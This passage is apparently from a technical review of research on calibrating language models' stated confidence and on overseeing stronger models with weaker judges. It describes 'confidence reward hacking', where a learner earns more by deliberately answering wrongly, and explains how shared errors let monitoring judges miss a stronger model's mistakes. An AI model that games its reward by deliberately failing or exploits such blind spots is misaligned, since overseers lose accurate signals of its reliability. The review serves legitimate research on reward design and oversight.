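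Two additions would make the experiment more informative. The first is to give GPT-4o wrong answer keys for some questions. A learner that follows the key would become less confident in its correct answers to questions of that kind, while one that relies on its own knowledge would change less. The second is to have every trained learner state its confidence in the same set of answers, such as those the untrained learner gave. This would keep accuracy fixed, so any difference in ECE would have to come from the stated confidence. No independent replication of CritiCal appears to have been published. Zong and colleagues could answer part of the question without new training by reporting each learner's Brier score and mean confidence on identical questions from their existing results.

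## Experiments that compare sources of feedback on confidence

In CritiCal, GPT-4o's critiques combined outcomes from the answer key with its own judgment, and the learner may also have used its own estimate of whether its answers were right. Other researchers have trained models on feedback that comes mainly from one of these sources. Nobody has compared all the sources on the same model, so they can only be compared across studies that used different models and questions.

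### A reward for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, each receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward for reasoning problems is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so always claiming certainty doesn't lower it.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward. They call the method RLCR. If the learner states a confidence *p*, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *p*)², which equals 2*p* − *p*², and a wrong answer earns −*p*². If the answer has a chance *a* of being right, the expected reward is

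*a*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *a*)*p*² = 2*ap* − *p*² = *a*² − (*p* − *a*)².

The last term is zero when *p* equals *a*, and any other stated confidence lowers the learner's average score. A learner that is right 70% of the time scores 0.49 on average if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 90% and 0.40 if it states 100%. The other term, *a*², grows with accuracy, so the learner also scores higher by giving the answer most likely to be right.

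The squared error alone would not have this second property. An honest learner with a 70% chance of being right would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, the maximum. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* and show that it can arise on practical datasets. Doubling the weight of the squared error in RLCR is enough to make it possible. An honest learner's expected reward becomes 2*a*² − *a*, which is negative whenever *a* is below one half, so the learner would earn more by deliberately failing any question it would probably get wrong anyway.

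A simpler reward lets the model decline to answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and about 99% when λ is 100. To maximize this reward, a model only has to distinguish whether its chance of being right is above a single threshold.

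Tan and colleagues prove that every confidence reward that resists hacking is equivalent to a weighted combination of such tests, one for each possible threshold, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. In RLCR, the test with threshold *t* has weight 2(1 − *t*). Stating 70% confidence amounts to answering in every test with a threshold below 70% and declining in the rest. For a stated confidence *p*, the weighted rewards add up to exactly 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one.

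### What outcomes taught the learners

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions so that the learner would often have good reason to doubt its answer. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including ones on mathematics, science and general knowledge.

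| Questions | Reward in training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Six other sets | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Six other sets | Right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

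On HotpotQA, the model rewarded only for right answers scored the same on calibration as if it had claimed certainty every time. Its ECE still fell from 0.53 to 0.37 with training, because accuracy rose. Damani and colleagues write that such training hurts calibration, which is true on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed and ECE got worse.

RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Giving every answer the same confidence would have produced a Brier score of about 0.235 at that accuracy. The learner scored 0.21, which shows that its confidence also partly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

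The learner wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward mattered much more than the analysis. Without the analysis, the learner's ECE was still only 0.09. When the model rewarded for right answers was asked to write the same analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate classifier, trained on whether that model's answers were right, achieved 0.07. So outcomes improved calibration both as rewards and as training labels.

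After RLCR training, the model still had an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by having the model assess the same answer several times and averaging the results. The Brier score improved only modestly because the assessments seldom differed much, so most of the remaining error must have been systematic. The model also gave mutually exclusive answers confidence scores that added up to more than 100%.

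Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, found a similar result with the same reward on factual questions. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The starting ECE is doubtful because they also report an overconfidence gap of 0.523 before training, and overconfidence cannot exceed ECE when both cover the same answers. The Brier score is safer evidence, and it fell from 0.504 to 0.166, well below the 0.230 that a constant confidence equal to the final accuracy would give.

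Guo and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity at the point where it states its confidence. Before training, the model mostly gave high figures for both right and wrong answers. Training led it to give low figures for many wrong answers but left its internal representations largely unchanged. They conclude that the pretrained model already had a weak signal of its own reliability, which training taught it to express. On this account, outcomes can teach a learner how reliable such a signal is, but only if the learner already has one.

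They trained another version to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. If the chance of success is *a*, the expected score is 3.5*a* with the marker and 7*a* − 2 without it, so using the marker gives a higher expected score when *a* is below about 57%. After training, 58.7% of wrong answers came with the marker, up from 38.0%. Average accuracy on six datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain probably came from formatting, since the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

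### Why the reward is not always enough

A learner must sometimes state lower confidence to discover that doing so can bring a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that three open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to the training problems. The paper proves that the training signal for any confidence level is at most proportional to how often the model states it. A model that gives 95% in 99 of 100 responses will therefore be slow to learn that 40% would have been better.

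The effect was still visible after RLCR training. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The paper's remedy is a preparatory round of training on the model's own past responses, with new confidence figures spread evenly over the scale. Each figure is halfway between the model's success rate on the question, measured over 50 attempts, and the outcome of that response. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers receive 80% and its wrong ones 30%. Averaged over all the responses, these figures come to 60%, so they do not bias the model's confidence on that question. The model learns reasoning only from the right answers, to avoid learning its own mistakes.

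The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on eight sets of mathematics questions, the subject it had trained on, and eight sets of other questions.

| Questions | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.332 |
| Mathematics | Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.311 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.144 |
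| Mathematics | Preparation, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.128 |
| Other subjects | None | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 | 0.452 |
| Other subjects | Reward for right answers only | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 | 0.503 |
| Other subjects | RLCR | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 | 0.311 |
| Other subjects | Preparation, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 | 0.232 |

Preparation improved every measure, but the results for other subjects remained poor. With RLCR alone, the model did worse on those subjects than if it had stated 44% confidence every time, which would have scored 0.246. With preparation, it did only slightly better than that baseline.

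Researchers disagree about whether training confidence in this way lowers accuracy. RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate than ordinary training in Damani and colleagues' main experiment, but about a point more accurate on mathematics in the table above. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, found that Qwen3-8B was 9.9 points less accurate on five mathematics tests when trained with RLCR than with their own method, which leaves the training for right answers unchanged.

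Their method adds a small network that reads the learner's internal activity and predicts whether the learner's answer is right. The network is trained on outcomes from the same training. Its ECE was 0.096, against 0.105 for RLCR, and its AUROC was 0.896, against 0.857. The learner's internal activity therefore contains a good deal of information about whether its answers are right. But the method requires access to the learner's internals and doesn't change the confidence the learner states.

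These learners depended on their own knowledge and on correct marking. None of them had a judge's confidence to copy, so no judge's calibration limited theirs.

### Advice from a weaker critic

Without an answer key, a judge has to contribute something of its own. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model suggest only a direction for revising a stronger model's answer, such as checking a missing condition. The critic does not have to be able to solve the problem. Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% of 60 competition mathematics problems in one attempt, yet its advice raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

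Some of the benefit of such advice comes from making a second attempt. Jin and colleagues gave Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, 16 attempts at each task in IFEval, a test of following instructions. At least one attempt succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks without critiques and on 90.8% with critiques from a smaller model. When they instead reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, where such critiques existed, the figure was still 88.0%. But the content of the critique mattered on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The figures there were 83.8% without critiques, 90.4% with the smaller model's critiques and 83.3% with the reused harmful ones.

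Jin and colleagues then trained the stronger model to answer without a critique as it would have with one. Before training, they had the stronger model revise its answer in response to each critique, and kept the critique only if the revised answer was correct and a second check found the advice relevant and useful. This filtering required the correct answers, although the weaker model did not need them.

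The trained model's average accuracy over eight attempts rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval, and from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 GPQA questions. The higher figures are the best results from several points during training, selected using the same questions. The gain on IFEval lasted to the end of training, but accuracy on GPQA fell back to 39.3%, so there is little evidence of a lasting improvement in scientific reasoning.

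The paper reports only accuracy, so it provides no evidence that a weak critic can improve a stronger model's calibration or make it better calibrated than the critic.

The filter would also work differently for confidence. If researchers kept only the critiques that moved the stated confidence closer to the outcome, every remaining critique would have raised confidence in a right answer or lowered it in a wrong one, whatever the critic thought of the reasoning. The outcomes would then determine the direction of the advice, and the critic would contribute only the explanation and perhaps the size of the change.

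### The learner's own consistency

A learner can also generate feedback on its confidence by answering the same question repeatedly. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google trained models to make their stated confidence match how consistently they answered, a match they call "faithful calibration" (*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, 2026).

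To measure faithfulness, the researchers sampled 20 more responses to each question and had another model check whether each one agreed with the original answer. If 15 agreed and 5 contradicted it, the learner's consistency was 75%, and a stated confidence of 75% was perfectly faithful. The final score averages how close the two figures are, giving equal weight to each part of the learner's range of consistency. A perfect score is 1, and stated confidence that is unrelated to consistency scores about 0.5.

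ECE instead compares confidence with accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times and states 100% confidence, it is perfectly faithful but as badly calibrated as possible.

The main reward, with a weight of 12, was for stating a figure close to the consistency. Calibration against outcomes and right answers each earned a reward with a weight of 1, so outcomes still had some influence on the training. The training also used "metacognitive" feedback, in which the model predicted how faithful its own figures were. When a response was more faithful than average, an accurate prediction could up to double that response's weight in training.

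The table gives averages over ten datasets. The Brier score compares each model's consistency with the outcomes, not its stated confidence.

| Model | Training | Faithful calibration | Accuracy | Brier score of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewards only | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewards and metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
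| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rewards only | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rewards and metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | None by the researchers | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None by the researchers | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |

Both small models ended up far more faithful than GPT-5. GPT-5 expressed its uncertainty in words, which another model converted into numbers, but the small models are still more faithful when their numbers are turned into words too, with scores of 0.82 and 0.83.

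This does not show that they were better calibrated than GPT-5 in the usual sense, because Qwen3-8B's Brier score equalled GPT-5's and Llama's was worse. With Llama, metacognitive feedback raised faithful calibration from 0.77 to 0.84, but the Brier score worsened from 0.20 to 0.26. Llama's accuracy was 41%, so stating 41% confidence on every answer would have scored 0.24. Its stated confidence predicted what it would answer next time better than before, even though its consistency had become less predictive of whether it was right.

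Comparing 20 of a learner's answers cannot reveal a mistake that it makes every time, and averaging a judge's reports has the same limit. A learner that is right 70% of the time but gives the same answer 95% of the time will learn to state 95% confidence.

### Raters who prefer confident answers

Companies often train assistants on people's preferences. Raters choose the better of two responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to give responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters like confident answers, the assistant learns to sound confident.

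Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found this preference in the reward models themselves, which favoured responses with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. One of their two corrections adds confidence scores to the reward model's training data, so that it learns to relate stated confidence to quality. The other adjusts each reward according to whether the response scored above or below the recent average. Both reduced calibration error without much effect on performance. But both rely on judgments of quality, so an answer that the judge overrates can still teach the learner to be confident.

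*The Polite Liar* (2025) traces the problem to the raters, arguing that they often choose a confident but slightly wrong response over a hedged but accurate one because the confident one seems more complete. The paper bases this argument on earlier work and reports no new experiment.

More recent evidence shows that models still seldom signal their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging only weakly distinguished the two (AUROC 0.56). However, the researchers classed only 2.1% of the wrong answers as assertive. The models were especially poor at admitting that a question was unclear. Of 471 answers to questions with missing context, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the gap before answering. Training on raters' preferences would be expected to produce this pattern, but the researchers did not test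 the cause.

A small change to the RLCR reward shows why more ratings would not help. Suppose raters' liking for confidence adds a bonus of *b* times the stated confidence. The expected reward becomes

*a*² − (*p* − *a*)² + *bp*,

which is highest when *p* = *a* + *b*/2. With a bonus of *b* = 0.2, a learner that is right 70% of the time should state 80%, and one that is right half the time should state 60%. A million more comparisons would measure *b* more precisely without making it any smaller. If the reward contains no penalty for miscalibration at all, the best figure is 100%.

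Adding raters would not help if most of them prefer confident responses, and a more capable learner may become better at satisfying that preference. To remove this bias, researchers have to use actual outcomes as feedback or hide each response's confidence from the raters.

### The sources compared

The table includes CritiCal for comparison.

| Source of feedback | What the judge or marker saw | What the researchers measured | Was the learner better calibrated than its judge? |
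|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, as rewards (Damani and colleagues; Guo and colleagues) | The learner's answer and the correct one | Accuracy, ECE and Brier score | There was no judge's confidence to compare. ECE fell to between 0.03 and 0.10 on familiar subjects |
| Outcomes, through a separate predictor (Ni and colleagues) | The learner's answer and the correct one | Accuracy, ECE and AUROC | There was no judge's confidence to compare. The predictor's ECE was 0.096 |
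| A weaker model's advice (Jin and colleagues) | The question and the learner's answer; the filter also used correct answers | Accuracy only | Unknown |
| The learner's own consistency (Liu and colleagues) | The learner's answer and 20 further responses | Faithful calibration, accuracy and the Brier score of consistency | The learner was its own judge |
| Preferences (Leng and colleagues) | Responses, including their stated confidence | Reward models' bias and the learner's calibration error | Not compared; the usual training made learners overconfident |
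| Critiques with an answer key (Zong and colleagues) | The learner's answer and confidence, and the correct answer | Accuracy, ECE and AUROC | One of two learners was on mathematics, helped by its higher accuracy |

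## Overseeing a stronger model's confidence with a weaker supervisor

Most of the learners that became well calibrated in these experiments trained on outcomes that someone could check. A supervisor that knows less than the learner often can't check such outcomes, but it can still give its best judgment of the answers, provide its own confidence for comparison, or test whether the learner is consistent.

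### Mistakes in marking

Suppose a judge errs at random on 10% of the answers it marks. If the learner is right 95% of the time, the judge correctly passes 85.5% of its answers and mistakenly passes another 0.5%. Training on this 86% pass rate teaches the learner to report 86% confidence, however many answers are marked.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can undo this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Let *s* be the share of right answers that the judge passes and *w* the share of wrong answers that it passes. If the learner's accuracy is *a*, the judge passes a share

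*m* = *sa* + *w*(1 − *a*)

of all its answers. Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (*m* − *w*)/(*s* − *w*).

In the example this is (0.86 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.95. The correction also works during training. If each pass counts as 1.125 and each fail as −0.125, the marks average 1 over right answers and 0 over wrong ones. A learner that minimises its squared distance from these marks settles at 95%.

Whether a judge overrates or underrates a learner depends on the learner's accuracy as well as the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. It overrates learners with an accuracy below 75% and underrates those above that.

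A lenient judge is harder to correct for. Suppose it passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones. A learner that is right 60% of the time then has a pass rate of 80% and learns to report 80% confidence. The formula would recover the 60% only if we knew that the judge passes half of all wrong answers, and we can't learn that from the marks. A faultless judge would produce the same pass rate for a learner that is right 80% of the time, as would a judge that passes three-quarters of wrong answers for a learner that is right only 20% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a judge monitoring a working AI agent reported no failures. Without independent checks by people, that result puts no limit on the true failure rate.

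*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the divisor *s* − *w* is then small. If a judge correctly marks 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong answers, the divisor is 0.2, so a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a five-point error in the estimated accuracy.

The same paper notes that applying a judge's error rates from one learner to another assumes that those rates are the same for both. A more capable learner is likely to break that assumption, since its remaining mistakes tend to be hard to spot. Suppose the lenient judge's next learner is right 90% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of its wrong answers. The pass rate is then 99%, from which the old correction gives an estimated accuracy of 98%, so the learner is wrong five times as often as the supervisor believes.

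### Errors that judge and learner share

A judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own gives no credit for right answers to questions it got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this by using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

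A judge that passes only answers matching its own does more damage to a learner's sense of which answers to doubt than to the learner's average confidence. Suppose the judge gets 70 of 100 questions right. The learner gets those 70 and 20 others right, and gives the same wrong answers as the judge on the remaining ten. The judge passes 80 answers, so a learner that predicts the judge's marks perfectly has an average confidence of 80%, ten points below its accuracy. But the judge passes all ten wrong answers and fails 20 right ones, so the learner's confidence has an AUROC of 0.39, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

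Adding judges doesn't reduce an error they all share, because averaging removes only what varies between them. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates the effect of averaging twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. The average is much more consistent, with noise at 0.29 of one evaluator's, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

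Checking one model against another fails for a different reason, which is that it raises an alarm only when they disagree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge the same claims. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

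If the weaker supervisor has an error rate of 10% and the stronger model has one of 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions when their errors are independent. This overlap can be as high as 5%, in which case the supervisor catches none of the stronger model's mistakes.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the correct answers. One can ask both models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts look the same as agreement on the truth, so no statistic calculated from the verdicts alone can count these errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims a typical pair jointly accepted were false, but contradictions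 could prove only 2% to 11% false.

### How similar models' errors are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

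A learner also gains less from a weaker judge's labels when the two models make similar errors. Across 12 pairings of judge and learner on 15 tasks, the correlation between the similarity of their errors and the gain from weak-to-strong training was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy. The weaker judges did contribute knowledge of their own. On questions that the judge got right and the stronger model got wrong even after training on correct answers, the learner trained on the judge's labels was right 42% of the time.

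Unfortunately, errors become more alike as models improve. Goel and colleagues found this in 130 models, and Kim and colleagues found it in more than 350. On one of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. However, the answers counted as correct were majority votes among 100 people, who were themselves divided on some questions, so part of the models' shared error may be reasonable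 disagreement.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open model. By the formula above, when one of the three frontier models is wrong, another is also wrong roughly 60% of the time, while a small model is also wrong only about 43% of the time. A weak judge would therefore catch more of a strong model's mistakes than another strong model would. It would also reject about a third of the strong model's right answers, compared with about 4% for another of the three, but those false alarms are closer to the random errors that Lee and colleagues' formula can remove.

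Choosing a different kind of judge reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Using one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because that share also depends on each model's accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

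### Calibrating without answers

If the supervisor can't mark answers reliably, its confidence may still help, as it did when Kong and colleagues used base models to correct instruct models. Their theorem guarantees that the correction improves the learner's score under the Brier score and other suitable proper scoring rules, by at least the distance between the learner's forecasts and the nearest forecasts compatible with the supervisor's. It does not guarantee a lower ECE, and it requires knowing how often each combination of the two models' confidence levels occurs.

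The guarantee also depends heavily on the judge being calibrated. In the investment example, the correction raised the learner's average forecast from 40% to the judge's 50%. If the investment actually doubles 45% of the time, the learner goes from five points too low to five points too high, and its Brier score doesn't change. If it doubles 42% of the time, the score gets worse by 0.006. The forecasts are the same whichever figure is true, so you can't tell from them alone whether the correction helped. When nothing else shows which model is better calibrated, Kong and colleagues suggest checking with a small set of known answers. The judge must also be informative. A dummy judge that gave every option the same probability lowered the learner's ECE much less than a real model did.

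Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use a base model to fit a single number, the temperature, which makes all of a tuned model's probabilities more or less extreme. Matching the base model's confidence on every question would make the tuned model underconfident. If the base model is right 65% of the time and has an average confidence of 65%, a tuned model that matches this confidence but is right 75% of the time will be underconfident by ten points, and the gap widens as the tuned model gets stronger. Most of this underconfidence comes from questions on which the models disagree, because there the base model's confidence refers to a different answer. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where the two models agree.

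They used three small base models to recalibrate GPT-4o on medical exam questions. GPT-4o's ECE was 21.2% beforehand.

| Base model (judge) | Judge's ECE | GPT-4o's ECE afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.4% | 7.0% |

GPT-4o ended up better calibrated than Llama, the much weaker model that judged it. The judges differed far more from each other in calibration than GPT-4o's three results did, probably because a single temperature fitted to many questions can't reproduce a judge's mistakes on particular ones. But the method doesn't guarantee good calibration. An answer that a stronger model also gives is probably right more often than the base model's confidence implies, which would make the fitted temperature too cautious. The learner is usually less accurate on questions where the models disagree, so applying the same temperature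 there causes an error in the other direction, and the two errors may not cancel.

Measuring how often a learner agrees with itself requires no second model. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) generate two answers to each training question and record whether they match. A single match or mismatch is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the model's consistency on that question, so they pool the results for many answers with similar scores. When the model is later used, it answers each question only once. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the average ECE was 0.268 for the confidence the models stated in words and 0.197 for the probabilities they assigned to their own text. Using the matches to correct those probabilities lowered the ECE to 0.069, compared with 0.051 for a version trained with the correct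 answers.

Zollo and colleagues prove that the corrected confidence approaches the model's self-agreement as the number of questions grows. They don't prove that self-agreement matches accuracy, and the gap between the two was larger outside mathematics. When they measured self-agreement almost exactly, with 100 extra answers per question, and used it as the confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on general and scientific questions. More answers would not reduce the second figure, because it comes from mistakes the model makes repeatedly.

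### Questions on which experts disagree

Even the best available supervisors disagree on some questions, and the usual practice is to take a majority vote. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes a learner overconfident. In the paper's artificial example, 70% of annotators give one label to a group of ambiguous cases and 30% give another. The majority label leaves out that split, much as a judge's top choice leaves out its uncertainty. Recalibrating on majority labels cut the ECE measured against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE measured against individual annotators' labels from 6.3% to 9.6%.

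The remedy is to keep one randomly chosen annotator's label for each case, which takes fewer labels than a vote. Across many cases, these labels preserve the split among annotators, and in the tests this worked as well as keeping every annotator's label.

This gives the right target when the question has no settled answer or the user wants to know what an expert would say, but not when there is a fact the experts don't know. If 70% of dermatologists think a mole is harmless, it doesn't follow that 70% of such moles are, and a biopsy may show that most of the dermatologists made the same mistake. A learner that could detect what the experts miss would lose accuracy by matching their proportions.

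### What verified answers buy

Since shared errors are invisible in the marks, someone has to establish the truth in at least some cases. The number needed depends on the size of the gap and the level of confidence. If a learner says *p* and its accuracy differs from that by *g*, the gap equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, after

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*g*²

verified answers. A sample of that size would detect the gap only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. The last column gives the number needed to detect it 80% of the time.

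| Stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Gap equals 1.96 standard errors | Detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 138 | about 320 |
| 99% | 98% | 380 | about 980 |

These numbers are for a single level of confidence, and the figures for 99% are rough because they are based on a few wrong answers.

A weak judge's marks can make an estimate from such a sample more precise, but only slightly. If the learner is right 60% of the time and the judge passes half of the learner's wrong answers, about 100 of 250 verified answers will be wrong, which is enough to estimate the judge's leniency and correct its marks. Even with unlimited marks from the judge, the corrected estimate of the learner's accuracy has a standard error of four percentage points. Ignoring the judge and counting the right answers among the 250 gives a smaller standard error of 3.1 points.

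*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a better method, which starts from the verified answers and uses the marks only to reduce their noise. With unlimited marks, the share of verified answers it saves is the squared correlation between the marks and the truth. That is 37% here, so 250 verified answers with the marks give the same precision as 400 without them. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the learner can never save more than half.

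The sample must include answers that the judge and the learner agree on, because the errors they share are among those answers. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on models' internal activity to rank such answers by how suspicious they were. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the most suspicious tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. A reviewer looking for mistakes should start with the most suspicious answers. But measuring calibration requires a random sample, because those answers would make the learner look worse than it is.

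### Outcomes that arrive later

Forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes without a judge, but a supervisor who uses those outcomes as they arrive can introduce a new bias. Suppose a learner answers many questions of the form "Will this happen within a year?" and correctly gives each event a 30% chance. If the events that do happen are spread evenly over the year, 15% of the questions will have resolved "yes" after six months and none "no", because a "no" is certain only at the deadline. Judged on the resolved questions alone, the learner's forecasts would look far too low, and training on those outcomes would push them up. To avoid this bias, the supervisor has to wait until the whole batch is due. By then a new model may have replaced the learner, and a correction fitted to the old model's forecasts may not suit the new one.

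### Questions nobody can check

For questions whose answers never become known, the supervisor has to rely on calibration learned from other questions. Zollo and colleagues' results show that this calibration can transfer poorly. The table gives the ECE when the correction used questions from the same dataset as the test, and when it used questions from a different dataset of the same broad kind.

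| Source of confidence | Mathematics, same dataset | Mathematics, different dataset | Other questions, same dataset | Other questions, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Text probabilities, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Score learned from internal activity, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |

On mathematics, a large improvement on one collection of problems became a loss on another. The score learned from the model's internal activity did better, but its advantage over uncorrected probabilities almost disappeared. On the other questions, both methods kept more than half of their improvement. The AUROC of Gorbett and colleagues' detector also fell on new datasets, from 0.82 to about 0.65. In the experiments on rewards for honest confidence, calibration was likewise much worse on unfamiliar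 questions.

All these tests used questions with known answers, because the answers were needed for scoring. They therefore don't show whether calibration carries over to questions nobody can check. Calibration may well be worse on those questions because they are likely to be harder. The nearest available test is to train on easy questions and measure calibration on hard ones that only specialists can verify, or on forecasts whose outcomes will be known later.

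### Whether confidence is easier to supervise than answers

There is a good case that a weak supervisor can oversee a stronger model's confidence more easily than its answers. Supervising answers requires a judge that knows the right one, whereas calibration depends on how often a group of answers is right, which even a poor judge can estimate if its errors are random. Gross overconfidence is especially easy to correct. Suppose a learner says 90% and is right 60% of the time, and the judge errs on 10% of answers, so it marks 58% of them correct. A supervisor who wrongly believes the judge errs on 5% will estimate the learner's accuracy at 59%, and one who believes it errs on 15% will estimate 61%. Either estimate would remove nearly all of the learner's overconfidence. GPT-4o's improvement under supervision from base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters also supports this view.

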